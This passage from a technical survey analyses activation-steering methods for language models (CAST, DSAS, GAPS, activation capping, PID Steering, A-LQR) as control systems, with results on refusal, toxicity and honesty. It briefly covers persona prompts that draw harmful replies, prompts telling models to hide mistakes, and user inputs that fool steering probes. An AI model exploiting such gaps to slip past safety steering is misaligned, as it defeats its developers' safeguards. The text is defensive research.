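The left side of the inequality is the cosine similarity between h and its projection on c. Lee and colleagues apply a squashing function (tanh) to the projection before computing the similarity. To find the condition vector c, they collected activations on 4,050 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones, and took the direction along which the combined set varied most. They then searched for the layer and threshold that best separated the two groups, and for whether the similarity should fall above or below that threshold. For Hermes 2 Pro, the search gave layer 7 and a similarity below 0.048.

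They tested the method on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they had not used to build the vectors. The table gives refusal rates in percent, before and after steering.

| Model | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8 → 90.7 | 0.0 → 2.2 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 → 86.2 | 5.2 → 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 → 83.3 | 1.0 → 2.4 |

Once the prompt or the generated text meets the condition, CAST adds the refusal vector on every later forward pass. A single false positive can therefore turn an entire answer into a refusal. The steered models still answered 9% to 17% of the harmful prompts, either because the prompts didn't meet the condition or because the vector was too weak.

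The quality of the signal also depends on how distinct the contexts are. Lee and colleagues reversed the test to make a model refuse everything outside one category. This worked better when the permitted category was hate speech than when it was legal opinions, whose prompts are closer in meaning to those in other categories.

Hegazy, Elhoushi and Alanwar (2025), in *Guiding Giants*, replaced the threshold with a small neural network, which they call the controller. It takes the activations at the last token of the prompt, from the last third of the model's layers, and computes an overall scale s and a weight w for each layer. The edit at layer ℓ is

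h* = h + s w(ℓ) α d,

with α = 2 in the main tests. The controller does this once, and its output then applies to every token of the reply. Hegazy and colleagues trained it to give s near 1 for harmful prompts and near 0 for benign ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, refusals of prompts from the ToxicChat collection rose from 32% to 93%, against 46% with CAST. In a test of general helpfulness, judges preferred the steered model's answers to the unsteered model's 49.8% of the time, so there was no visible loss.

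If the controller sets s near zero for a harmful prompt, the whole reply goes unsteered. The controller also seems to apply some steering to benign prompts. Raising α from 2 to 4 lowered the helpfulness figure from 49.8% to 42.1%, which could not happen if s were exactly zero for every benign prompt. The same change raised ToxicChat refusals by only 2 points.

The role of the layer weights is less clear. Replacing them with a constant 0.5 reduced refusals from 93.0% to 71.8%, so an uneven pattern across layers worked better than an even one. This does not show that the controller learned which layers each prompt needs. The training loss, as Hegazy and colleagues write it, contains only s, so it sends no gradient to the final connections that produce the weights, and those connections should stay at their random starting values. The average weight was 0.509, about what an untrained output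 of this kind would give.

DSAS, which the previous section compared with CLAS, measures the signal at every token and every steered layer. With an ordinary steering vector, its edit is

h* = h + g(h) α d, where g(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c · h + b))).

The gate g is a logistic probe's estimate of the probability that the activation belongs to the undesired behaviour. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained one probe per layer on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. Because it is rarely obvious which words make a sentence toxic, they trained on the average activation of each sentence, but the probe is applied to single tokens. In Gemma 2 (2B), tokens the probe classed as toxic and non-toxic were, on average, 2.84 times as far apart as the toxic and non-toxic sentence averages. A strength tuned without the gate may therefore be too weak once the gate is added.

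A wrong reading in DSAS affects one token at one layer, so it does less harm than a wrong reading in CAST. Systematic errors matter more. A probe that can't separate the two groups gives values near 0.5 everywhere, which amounts to plain steering at half strength, with no protection for neutral text. That protection can make a large difference. In one example, the researchers steered a model away from bananas and gave it the opening of a fairy tale about an old man. Plain steering produced text about computer code, while DSAS at twice the global strength continued the tale.

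GAPS, which Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, introduced, adds a separate gate for each dimension of the activation. It keeps the token-level gate g from CAST or DSAS and multiplies the steering vector by two masks of zeros and ones:

h* = h + α g(h) (m₁ ⊙ m₂(h)) ⊙ d,

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The first mask, m₁, is fixed in advance and keeps only dimensions whose values differ reliably between examples of the desired and undesired behaviour. To measure this, Fereidouni and colleagues use the probability that a random undesired example has a higher value than a random desired one. With 700 examples of each, a dimension passes if this probability is below about 0.39 or above about 0.61.

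The second mask, m₂, changes with every token. For each dimension, the researchers fit one bell curve to the values in desired examples and another to the values in undesired ones. The mask is 1 if the current value is more likely under the undesired curve. This avoids steering a dimension whose value already fits the desired examples.

They compared the variants at the strength that gave the least toxicity while raising perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by no more than 5% and lowering a score on knowledge questions by no more than 3%. The figures are the percentage of continuations that were toxic.

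| Steering law | Gemma-3 (4B) | Qwen-3 (1.7B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.42 |
| CAST | 3.70 | 3.56 |
| CAST with both masks | 2.14 | 2.12 |
| DSAS | 3.52 | 4.06 |
| DSAS with fixed mask only | 2.06 | 3.18 |
| DSAS with changing mask only | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| DSAS with both masks | 0.48 | 2.32 |

The changing mask accounts for most of the improvement, which suggests that the current value in each dimension adds useful information to the token-level signal. On Qwen-3 with DSAS, using the fixed mask as well made the result slightly worse. The table also doesn't show whether a soft gate (DSAS) is better than a hard one (CAST), since DSAS narrowly beat CAST on one model and lost to it on the other. In tests by Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, DSAS with an ordinary steering vector did better than CAST on all three models. On Gemma 2, 3.5% of the output was toxic with DSAS and 14.1% with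 CAST.

Individual readings in GAPS can be very unreliable. If the two bell curves have equal width, a dimension that only just passes the first mask has means about 0.4 standard deviations apart. The second, changing mask would then misclassify about 42% of desired values. One such error has little effect among thousands of dimensions, but if the token-level gate opens by mistake, the masks still let through a large part of the edit. The changing mask is also calculated as if desired and undesired text were equally common. Fereidouni and colleagues suggest a lower prior probability for the undesired behaviour where most conversations are benign, so the mask would steer less readily.

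### The slope that frozen-parameter analysis leaves out

In all these methods except the one-time controller, steering can change the signal that sets the steering. To see what this does, let the signal be z = c · h and let the strength be a smooth function of it, so that the steering law is

h* = h + α(z) d.

A frozen-parameter analysis holds α constant. The edit then adds a constant vector, and a small change δh in the activation passes through it unaltered. In mathematical terms, the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of h* with respect to h, is the identity matrix I. In use, however, the change δh also shifts z by c · δh, which changes the strength by α′(z)(c · δh). The true Jacobian is therefore

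I + α′(z) d cᵀ.

The extra term depends on the slope of the schedule, so a high strength that stays constant adds nothing, while a modest strength that changes steeply can add a lot. Taking the projection on c gives the effect on the signal itself:

change in z after the edit = (1 + α′(z) c · d) × change in z before the edit.

If the strength α(z) rises with z and the steering pushes z down, c · d is negative, so a gentle slope α′(z) shrinks deviations in z. When α′(z) |c · d| exceeds 1, deviations change sign, and when it exceeds 2, they also grow. If c and d are at right angles, the edit doesn't change z at that layer, but later layers or tokens may still turn a push along d into a change along c.

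In DSAS, the probe's raw score is c · h + b, and the logistic curve has a maximum slope of 1/4. Suppose a full-strength edit lowers the raw score by D. At the curve's steepest point, the edit multiplies a small deviation in the score by 1 − D/4, so if D is more than 8, it can reverse and enlarge the deviation. This calculation covers only one layer's edit, not what the next layer does to the result.

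Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues recognise that they trained their probes on unsteered activations but apply them to activations that earlier layers have already steered. They argue that this does little harm, because an activation that has already moved away from the undesired region gets a lower gate value and weaker steering. Gates they trained on steered activations performed about as well overall. Weakening the steering as the activation moves away is negative feedback, which steadies a loop when the gate's slope is gentle but causes oscillation when it is too steep. Average toxicity scores might not reveal the oscillation.

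Control engineers have met this problem many times. Rugh (1995), in *Gain Scheduling For Robust Linear Controllers*, gives the extra terms a formal name, "hidden coupling terms". Practitioners had long recognised their effect as a limitation of gain scheduling. Rugh's group reviewed a proposed missile autopilot, found many such terms in it and suggested a different way of scheduling. *Handling Hidden Coupling Terms in Gain-Scheduling Control Design*, which also uses a missile autopilot as its example, warns that designers generally neglect these terms even though they can destabilise the finished system.

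MathWorks' *Hidden Couplings in Gain-Scheduled Control* gives an example in which the order of two operations can determine whether a controller is stable. The controller adds up past errors and multiplies by a gain that depends on the plant's output. One version multiplies each error before adding it to the sum, and the other multiplies the finished sum. The two are identical when the gain is constant. When the output changes, the second version rescales the entire stored sum, even though no new error has occurred. After a large change of setpoint, the first version settled and the second oscillated indefinitely. When MathWorks scheduled the gain on the setpoint instead of the output, both versions were stable.

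### An unstable gate in the token loop

The same effect can arise from token to token. In the following invented example, z(t) is a probe's reading at token t, and higher readings mean more of the undesired behaviour. The reading follows

z(t+1) = 0.8 z(t) + 0.2 (z₀ + 10) − 0.5 α(z(t)),

with the strength given by

α(z) = 8 / (1 + exp(−k(z − z₀))).

Each reading includes 80% of the previous one, and each unit of steering strength lowers the next reading by 0.5. Without steering, the reading settles at z₀ + 10. When the reading is z₀, the gate sets the strength to 4, which is just enough to hold the reading there. The number k sets how sharply the gate opens.

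With the strength held constant at any value, a deviation shrinks to 80% of its size at each token, so the loop passes the frozen-parameter check everywhere. But the slope of the gate at z₀ is 2k, so a reading that is one unit too high also raises the strength by about 2k, which lowers the next reading by k. The true multiplier at z₀ is

0.8 − 0.5 × 2k = 0.8 − k.

If k = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.3, and deviations shrink faster than at constant strength. If k = 2, the multiplier is −1.2, so each deviation changes sign and grows by 20%. The loop is stable only for k below 1.8.

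Because the strength stays between 0 and 8, the oscillation at k = 2 stops growing and becomes a steady alternation. On successive tokens, the reading switches between 0.58 above and 0.58 below z₀, and the strength switches between 6.1 and 1.9. Averaged over the reply, the reading is z₀ and the strength is 4, as the designer intended, so only a token-by-token record would show the fault.

But a gentler gate is less selective. When the reading is two units below z₀, the gate with k = 2 applies a strength of only 0.14, while the gate with k = 0.5 still applies 2.2, so text that needs little steering gets a considerable amount. CAST's hard threshold is the extreme case of a steep gate, but CAST avoids switching back and forth because it leaves the vector on once triggered.

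### Weakening the feedback

One remedy is to measure the signal before the edit can reach it. An edit affects only the layers above it, so a signal measured at or below the lowest steered layer avoids the layer loop and edited cache entries. GAPS meets this condition in its published tests because it measures and edits at a single layer. CAST's test at layer 7 also meets it if all the steered layers are higher. However, an early layer may represent the context less clearly, and steering can still affect the signal through the generated text, which the model reads at every layer.

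Filtering smooths the signal by averaging it over recent tokens. The gate then uses

m(t) = (1 − β) m(t−1) + β z(t)

instead of z(t), where a smaller β means a longer memory. In the example with k = 2, setting β to 0.5 stabilises the loop, and oscillations shrink to about 63% of their size per token. With β = 0.1 they shrink more slowly, to about 85%. The filter also takes seven tokens to move halfway to a new level, by which time a harmful answer may be well under way. Where steering takes several tokens to affect the text, the filter's delay can even cause an oscillation of its own.

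Rugh describes a different use of past values, which is to account for how fast the scheduling variable is changing. A controller that does this can partly compensate for the change, and Rugh reports substantial improvements over designs that use only the current value. In that theory, the scheduling signal is external, so it doesn't apply directly to a signal that steering changes.

Fixing the strength for a whole turn removes the slope. The controller of Hegazy and colleagues does this by using activations from the prompt alone. In the example, a strength fixed at 4 gives a multiplier of 0.8 whatever the value of k. However, the steering no longer responds to what happens during the reply. Suppose a change of topic adds 1 to the reading at every token. The reading eventually rises by 5 with the strength fixed, but by only about 1.5 with the gate at k = 0.5, because the gate increases the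 strength to oppose the change. The feedback can also return between turns if the signal for the next reply comes from the whole conversation, which includes the earlier steered replies. Using only the user's messages avoids most of this, though users react to what the model wrote.

A separate classifier can supply the signal without using the steered model's activations. If it reads only the user's messages, steering can't affect its label during that turn, but if it also reads the reply as the model writes it, steering affects the signal through the words. The extra model takes time and memory, and it delays the first token if the steering strength depends on its output. Probes inside the model add much less overhead. When Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) generated one reply at a time, it produced 24.9 tokens per second with DSAS and 26.2 with plain steering. Users can write inputs that cause a probe, a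 learned controller or a separate classifier to give the wrong signal.

A designer who keeps an internal signal can instead include the slope in the design from the start, which *Handling Hidden Coupling Terms in Gain-Scheduling Control Design* recommends for autopilots. For the simple token loop, this takes two measurements. One is the share a of a deviation that remains in the next token's reading when the strength is constant. The other is the amount q by which one extra unit of strength lowers that reading. Sampling makes single readings noisy, so both would have to be averages over many continuations of the same text. The multiplier is then a − q α′(z), and if a is between 0 and 1 and the strength rises with the signal, the loop is stable as long as

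α′(z) < (1 + a) / q.

With a = 0.8 and q = 0.5, the strength may rise by at most 3.6 for each unit of the signal. Both a and q probably differ between contexts, so the slope should not exceed the lowest of the contexts' limits.

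## Designing the steering law for each context

Once a signal has identified the context, the designer needs an edit to apply there, which corresponds to step 3 of the classical procedure. Published steering laws differ most in how they treat a token that already shows the wanted behaviour. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) argues that pushing such a token further adds little to the behaviour. The push still moves the activation away from the values that occurred in training, and this displacement accumulates over the text.

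### What each law does to a token already on target

Let v be the steering vector scaled to length 1, so the projection v·h is the reading of the activation h along that direction. In a hypothetical context, texts with the wanted behaviour have an average reading of 10, and other texts have an average of 4. The table gives the reading after the edit for tokens that start at 4, 8, 10 (already on target) and 13.

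| Law | Edited activation | 4 | 8 | 10 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant addition | h + 6v | 10 | 14 | 16 | 19 |
| Removal of the direction | h − (v·h) v | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cap at 10 | h − min(v·h − 10, 0) v | 10 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| Setpoint of 10 | h + (10 − v·h) v | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Setpoint of 10, conditional | the same edit, but only if v·h < 7 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 13 |
| Mirror at 7 | h + 2(7 − v·h) v, but only if v·h < 7 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 13 |
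| PID Steering | h + u, with u computed beforehand (here 7v) | 11 | 15 | 17 | 20 |
| A-LQR | h + (10 − v·h) Kv, with v·Kv = 0.7 | 8.2 | 9.4 | 10 | 10.9 |

Constant addition adds the difference between the two averages, so it corrects the average off-target token exactly but also pushes the on-target token from 10 to 16.

Removal sets the target reading to 0, so it leaves a token unchanged only if its reading is already 0. If harmless text usually has a reading of 4, removal changes the average harmless token by 4, while a setpoint of 4 would leave it unchanged. Any unconditional setpoint law also erases the differences between tokens along v, which matters if v carries other information, such as the topic.

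*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) compared constant addition with the two conditional laws in the table. Both conditional laws change a token only if its reading is below a boundary, which comes from a classifier trained on replies with and without the behaviour. The setpoint law moves the reading to a fixed target, and the mirror law reflects it across the boundary. With a boundary of 7 and a target of 10, the setpoint law moves a reading of 6.9 to 10 but leaves 7.1 unchanged, so its correction jumps at the boundary. The mirror law moves 6.9 only to 7.1, but it sends the lowest readings past the target, so 0 becomes 14.

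The researchers gave models system prompts that told them to hide a mistake or be dismissive, then tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering. On Llama-3.3-70B, all three laws worked in single replies, raising honesty to 62–77 out of 100 and compassion to 71–78, while coherence stayed at 87–95. The laws differed more on general ability tests, where constant addition lowered scores the most and the mirror law lowered them the least. The setpoint law reduced ability only when it steered Llama towards honesty. Over conversations of five or ten turns, constant addition made the model repeat itself much more than the conditional laws did.

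These results fit the table. A constant push wastes little under a malicious prompt, where most tokens need correcting, but it mostly causes damage on a general knowledge test, where few do. A designer who can't predict which tokens will need steering in a context should therefore prefer a law that measures the reading before steering.

A law can also keep the size of the edit fixed and vary how often it applies it. Eshraghi's group designed such a law, called CLABS, to steer a chosen share of tokens. It measures the error e as the setpoint minus the current reading, in standard deviations, and keeps a running average ē of recent errors. The probability of steering a token is

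p = p₀ + κ₁ e + κ₂ ē, limited to between 0 and 1,

where p₀, κ₁ and κ₂ are constants. An on-target token has e = 0, but it may still get the full push if recent tokens fell short. With p₀ = 0.2, κ₂ = 0.2 and an average recent error of 1, its chance is 40%. Eshraghi and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which tokens to steer, with the same share of tokens steered in each. CLABS and a simpler threshold rule changed behaviour the most and preserved fluency best, and CLABS had its clearest advantage when it could steer only a few tokens.

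### Activation capping

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used a cap to keep chat models in their usual role. They asked models to play 275 characters and recorded the activations. The Assistant Axis is the average activation of ordinary replies minus the average for replies in which the model fully played a character. A high reading therefore means that the model is acting as its normal assistant self. The law, which they call activation capping, is

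h* = h − min(v·h − τ, 0) v.

Despite the name, τ is a floor. If the reading is below τ, the edit raises it to τ. Otherwise, the edit is zero.

The researchers collected readings from 912,000 replies, with and without role-play, and tried setting τ at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. It was also close to the average reading of ordinary assistant replies, so even ordinary text probably gets many small edits. Capping helped only when they applied it at several neighbouring layers. The best ranges were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

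The researchers tested the cap on 1,100 prompts that told the model to adopt a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. Without steering, between 65% and 89% of these prompts drew harmful replies, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. After a reduction of that size, roughly a quarter to a third of the prompts would still draw harmful replies. The researchers also used these same tests to choose the layers and the threshold, so the effect on new prompts could be smaller.

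Even a fixed cap makes different edits in different contexts, because the readings vary with context. In simulated conversations, the models stayed in the normal range when discussing coding and writing, but drifted towards other personas in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The latest user message predicted the next reading well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77) but hardly predicted how much the reading changed from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). Drift therefore seems to depend mainly on what the user has just written, although users also respond to earlier replies.

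Lu and colleagues also replayed troubling conversations with the cap applied. In one, the unsteered Qwen model promised exclusive companionship to a user who was withdrawing from other people. The capped model still offered support but suggested contact with others. The replay reused the user's original messages, so it can't show how the rest of the conversation would have gone.

The same cap may not suit every context. "Angel" and "demon" personas were about equally far from the normal assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. A cap strict enough to block the demon would also interfere with the angel, so a designer might want a looser cap for harmless fiction.

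Language is a clearer reason to vary the threshold. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed the axis for Qwen3-32B separately in 31 languages. The average ordinary reply was below the English threshold in every language except English, and the gap was largest in languages with little text on the web. Applying the English threshold to Swahili would therefore alter ordinary replies that need no correction.

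The directions also differed, with cosine similarity to the English axis ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, while two measurements of the English axis had a similarity of 0.969. But when Yoo and colleagues used constant addition to reduce harmful replies in nine languages, each language's own axis worked only slightly better than the English one. The difference was 1.8 percentage points at the lowest strength and was not statistically significant at higher strengths. A designer should therefore probably adjust the threshold by language before adjusting the direction. Language is also a convenient scheduling variable because it is easy to detect and seldom changes during a conversation. However, the researchers measured where the readings lie and did not test how capping with a separate threshold for each language changes the replies.

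### PID Steering

The most common industrial controller, PID, has proportional, integral and derivative parts. Nguyen and colleagues interpret constant addition as the proportional part alone. It applies u(k) = K_p r(k) at layer k, where K_p is the gain and r(k), the difference in means at that layer, represents the average error.

Proportional control leaves a lasting error when something keeps disturbing the plant. Suppose the average error moves from layer to layer as

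e(k+1) = e(k) − u(k) + 1,

where the 1 is a constant disturbance. With u(k) = 0.5 e(k) and a starting error of 6, the errors are 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on, and they settle at 2. At that point the correction is 1, which only cancels the disturbance. A higher gain leaves a smaller error but makes oscillation more likely.

PID Steering adds two terms:

u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i [r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K_d [r(k) − r(k−1)].

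The integral term, with gain K_i, adds up the errors from earlier layers. As long as an error persists, the sum grows, until it cancels the disturbance by itself. With K_i = 0.1 in the example, the error goes to zero, but it first overshoots, passing zero after five layers and reaching −0.64 after eight. It takes about 15 layers to come back within 0.1 of zero, nearly half the depth of a 32-layer model. If the edits stay at their limit for a long time, the sum can also grow far too large, a problem called integral windup.

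The derivative term reacts to the change in error since the previous layer. When the error is falling, the term is negative, so it weakens the push and can reduce overshoot. Nguyen's group found this effect in a pretrained Qwen2.5-3B model and in a randomly initialised 150-layer network. But the term does not always reduce overshoot. In the one-number example, K_d = 0.2 increases it from 0.64 to 0.79, because the slower approach gives the sum more time to grow.

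The researchers tested PID Steering on 1,000 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations, averaged over ten runs.

| Steering vector | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.17 | 5.80 |
| Difference in means (Mean-AcT) | 1.12 | 1.78 |
| The same, recomputed at each layer after steering the earlier ones | 0.68 | 1.21 |
| PID Steering | 0.51 | 0.72 |

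Most of the reduction comes from the difference in means, and recomputing it layer by layer helps further. The integral and derivative terms add a smaller improvement of 0.17 points on Gemma, less than the standard deviation between runs (0.21), and 0.49 points on Llama, about the same as the standard deviation. A language-model judge ranked the last three methods in the same order on both models, so the improvement from these terms is probably real but modest.

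The side effects were small. On Llama, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 9.06 to 9.56, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 65.3% to 64.5%. On Gemma, perplexity rose from 13.98 to 15.22 and MMLU accuracy fell from 53.1% to 51.3%.

In a sweep of the gains on Gemma-2-2B, toxicity fell sharply as K_i rose from 0 to 0.05 and then levelled off. The derivative term mattered mainly at high K_i, where it kept results from getting worse. Nguyen and colleagues chose the gains one at a time, which they acknowledge may miss better combinations.

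### Whether PID Steering is really feedback

Skifstad and colleagues class PID Steering as open-loop because it computes its corrections in advance. Even the integral term adds up errors from the training examples, regardless of what the model is currently writing. Suppose two prompts have errors of 2 and 10, and the average training error is 6. A correction of 6 overshoots the target by 4 on the first prompt and falls short by 4 on the second.

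Nguyen's group could answer that the feedback happens during design. They recompute the average difference at each layer after steering all the earlier ones, so the vector for layer 20 already accounts for what the edits at layers 1 to 19 did to the average activation. Their stability analysis also concerns this average error. Applying a precomputed vector takes only one addition per layer, and it can't cause oscillation the way a steep gate can, because the vector doesn't depend on the current activation.

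PID Steering can correct errors that all texts in a context share, but not differences between prompts, so it suits a narrow context better than a broad one. A schedule could help, since separate PID vectors for medical questions and role-play would each need to cover less variation.

### How A-LQR calculates its edits

A-LQR also starts from the difference in means at each layer. If μ is the length of that difference and v is its direction, the setpoint is

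β* = λμ,

where the designer chooses one number λ for all layers. Scaling by μ is necessary because activations differ in size between layers.

λ needs to be chosen with care because μ is the gap between two averages, while the setpoint is a distance from zero. In the invented context μ is 6, so λ = 1 gives a setpoint of 6, which would pull the average on-target token down from 10. The designer would need λ = 1.67 to keep it at 10. The same λ can also affect some behaviours much more than others. When Skifstad's group steered stories towards football and church together with λ = 1, football appeared in 61% of them and church in 18%.

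The designer then linearises each layer by computing its Jacobian A at the average activation of the wanted examples. A small deviation δz then moves through the layer approximately as

δz(k+1) = A(k) δz(k) + u(k).

With this model, the designer can apply the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard method from the 1960s. LQR finds the edits that minimise a weighted sum of the squared deviations and squared edits over all layers. The designer chooses the weights, and raising the weight on deviations relative to the weight on edits makes the steering stronger.

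The calculation starts at the last layer, where the penalty for any remaining deviation is known, and works backwards. One layer earlier, it weighs the penalty for an edit against the penalty the deviation would incur later. This gives the best gain for that layer and the penalty for any deviation entering it, which is then used to calculate the gain for the layer before.

Suppose a deviation is a single number, all the weights are 1, and each layer amplifies deviations by 10%. Counting back from the end, the last three gains are then 0.55, 0.68 and 0.70. If each layer instead halves deviations, the last two gains are 0.25 and 0.26. LQR applies smaller corrections in the second case because later layers will remove much of the error.

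In a real model, the gain K is a matrix for each layer, and the steering law is

u = (β* − v·z) Kv,

where z is the activation entering the layer. The bracket is the current error, so if the token is on target, the edit is zero. The vector Kv sets the direction of the push, which can differ from v because the calculation takes the following layers into account. The law acts on the newest token at every layer. Skifstad and colleagues also derive bounds on how far the reading can stray from the setpoint.

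### Results and costs of A-LQR

Skifstad's group compared A-LQR with PID Steering and with what they call S-PID, a PID controller that measures the error against A-LQR's setpoint as the model runs. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations, with the perplexity of the generated text in brackets.

| Model | No steering | PID Steering | S-PID | A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 (8.95) | 0.86 (8.20) | 0.80 (11.68) | 0.18 (12.26) |
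| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.40 (8.96) | 0.34 (12.67) | 0.66 (375.94) | 0.12 (22.35) |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 (6.74) | 0.70 (7.59) | 0.66 (8.10) | 0.12 (8.35) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.26 (8.32) | 0.96 (7.92) | 0.20 (8.77) | 0.14 (9.91) |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 (8.30) | 3.52 (8.99) | 0.60 (8.17) | 0.12 (9.01) |

A-LQR had the lowest toxicity of the three methods on every model. On Llama-3-8B, MMLU accuracy did not fall (66.0% before and 67.1% after), but perplexity rose by about a quarter. On Qwen-2.5-3B, perplexity more than doubled.

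S-PID measures the error as the model runs, while PID Steering uses a precomputed vector. Toxicity was almost the same under both methods on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. On Qwen-2.5-14B, PID Steering did not reduce toxicity at all, while S-PID cut it by about four fifths. On Qwen-2.5-3B, however, S-PID ruined the text. Feedback from the current activation can therefore correct errors that a precomputed vector misses, but it can also steer the model far too strongly. The truthfulness scores can't be used to compare the two methods because the published table gives PID Steering identical scores on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, which looks like a copying error.

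S-PID and A-LQR use the same setpoint, so comparing them should show whether the optimal-control calculation is worth doing. In a separate test on highly toxic prompts, S-PID reduced toxicity more than A-LQR did at λ of 1.5 or below, but on most models its text became incoherent at λ = 2. A-LQR's text was still mostly varied at λ = 2.5. This overstates A-LQR's advantage, because A-LQR steers less strongly at the same λ. Comparing settings that give similar toxicity is fairer.

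| Model | Method and λ | Toxic continuations (%) | Share of word pairs that are unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | S-PID, 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.58 |
| Gemma-2-2B | A-LQR, 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3-8B | S-PID, 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3-8B | A-LQR, 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.55 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | S-PID, 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.67 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | A-LQR, 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.76 |

A-LQR was better on Llama and Qwen, and S-PID was slightly better on Gemma. A-LQR's calculation seems to help on some models, but a designer should try S-PID first because it is simpler.

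Steering towards truthful answers reduced MMLU accuracy more on the larger models. The truthfulness score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. On Qwen-2.5-14B, A-LQR raised this score from 53.2 to 76.3, but MMLU accuracy fell from 78.8% to 71.7%. On Qwen-2.5-32B, the score rose from 55.3 to 84.7, and MMLU accuracy fell from 82.8% to 75.4%. On Llama-3-8B, the score rose less, from 46.2 to 63.6, with no loss of MMLU accuracy.

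Part of this damage may be avoidable. The researchers reused the cost weights they had tuned for toxicity. The law also drives every token to the setpoint, even in exam questions that need no truthfulness steering, and a gate could turn the steering off for those questions. The truthfulness gains may be somewhat overstated, because the steering direction came from the multiple-choice version of the benchmark, which has the same questions as the open-ended version used for testing.

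A-LQR also slows generation. On Llama-3-8B, speed dropped from 47 to 34 tokens per second, and the gain matrices took up 2 GB of memory on top of the model's 9.6 GB.

### One set of gains for every context

A-LQR uses the same gains in every context, which is reasonable only if the layers respond to small changes in much the same way whatever the text is about. Skifstad and colleagues tested whether this holds on Gemma-2-2B by computing 50 Jacobians at each layer and comparing them in pairs. Their similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and considers only the strongest directions of each Jacobian.

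For prompts on arbitrary topics, similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle. For prompts on a single topic, clouds, it was more even across layers, at around 0.5 in the middle. Three other models showed a similar pattern. In a mix of programming prompts and Japanese text, Jacobians from the same group were more alike than those from different groups. A controller designed around a programming prompt still tracked its target on Japanese input, although the theoretical bound on its error became much looser.

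Shared gains are therefore most doubtful in the middle layers, where steering often works well. In tests by Herbster and colleagues, for example, the best layers for honesty and compassion were about a third of the way through Llama-3.3-70B. A high similarity score does not guarantee that a shared gain will work, because the score compares the directions in which a layer's output changes most and ignores which input changes cause them. Two Jacobians can score 1 and still map the same edit to different output changes.

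Feedback tolerates some mismatch. In the one-number example, a gain of 0.68 suits a layer that multiplies deviations by 1.1, but deviations still shrink in any context where the true multiplier is between −0.32 and 1.68. In a real model, a deviation can also rotate into other directions, which the reading along v would miss.

A designer can test whether a context benefits from its own gains by treating it as an operating point. For medical questions, the designer would average the activations, compute the Jacobians at that average, derive gains for that context alone, and compare them with the shared gains on new medical questions. Skifstad's group measured how similar the Jacobians are but did not make this comparison.

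Separate gains for each context take little memory to store. The steering law uses K only in the product Kv, and both factors are fixed once the design is finished, so the software can store one vector per layer instead of a matrix. For Llama-3-8B, this reduces the gains from 2 GB to about half a megabyte per context, and it should also remove most of the slowdown. The most demanding step is computing the Jacobians for each new context, which took about 4 GB beyond the model itself on Qwen-2.5-14B with a memory-saving method.

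## Blending steering laws between contexts

A designer who has one steering law for medical questions and another for role-play still has to decide how to steer a role-play in which a doctor gives advice. Gain scheduling usually handles conditions between design points by interpolating between controllers, weighting each by how close the current condition is to its design point. This produces controllers that nobody designed, which can fail even when the controllers at the neighboring design points work.

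### What engineers interpolate

A simple method runs all the controllers at once and takes a weighted sum of their outputs. In *Stable Controller Interpolation for LPV Systems* (2008), Chang and Rasmussen point out that this can combine controllers of different sizes and structures. Other methods produce a single controller by interpolating the controllers' parameters. Leith and Leithead report that designers usually interpolate either the entries of the state-space matrices, which update the controller's memory and compute its output, or the gain, poles and zeros. Poles determine how quickly the effects of past inputs fade, and zeros determine which inputs the controller blocks.

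There is little theory behind these choices. In *LPV Controller Interpolation for Improved Gain-Scheduling Control Performance*, Wu and Kim (2002) list three common schemes, including both of these, and warn that the resulting controllers can destabilise the plant. *Gain-Scheduled Flight Control Law for Flexible Aircraft* (Puyou and Berard, 2007) describes how engineers at Airbus designed linear controllers for a grid of flight conditions, interpolated the constant gains, switched between the filters and then checked stability over the whole range.

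Most steering laws keep no state from one token to the next, so blending them only involves interpolating a vector, a strength and sometimes a setpoint.

### Two stable loops with an unstable average

Suppose a designer tracks two readings of a model's text, hedging and formality, and writes their deviations from target as a pair of numbers. A step matrix turns the deviations at one token into the deviations at the next. Under two different steering laws, the same model has the step matrices

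A1 = [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] and A2 = [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]].

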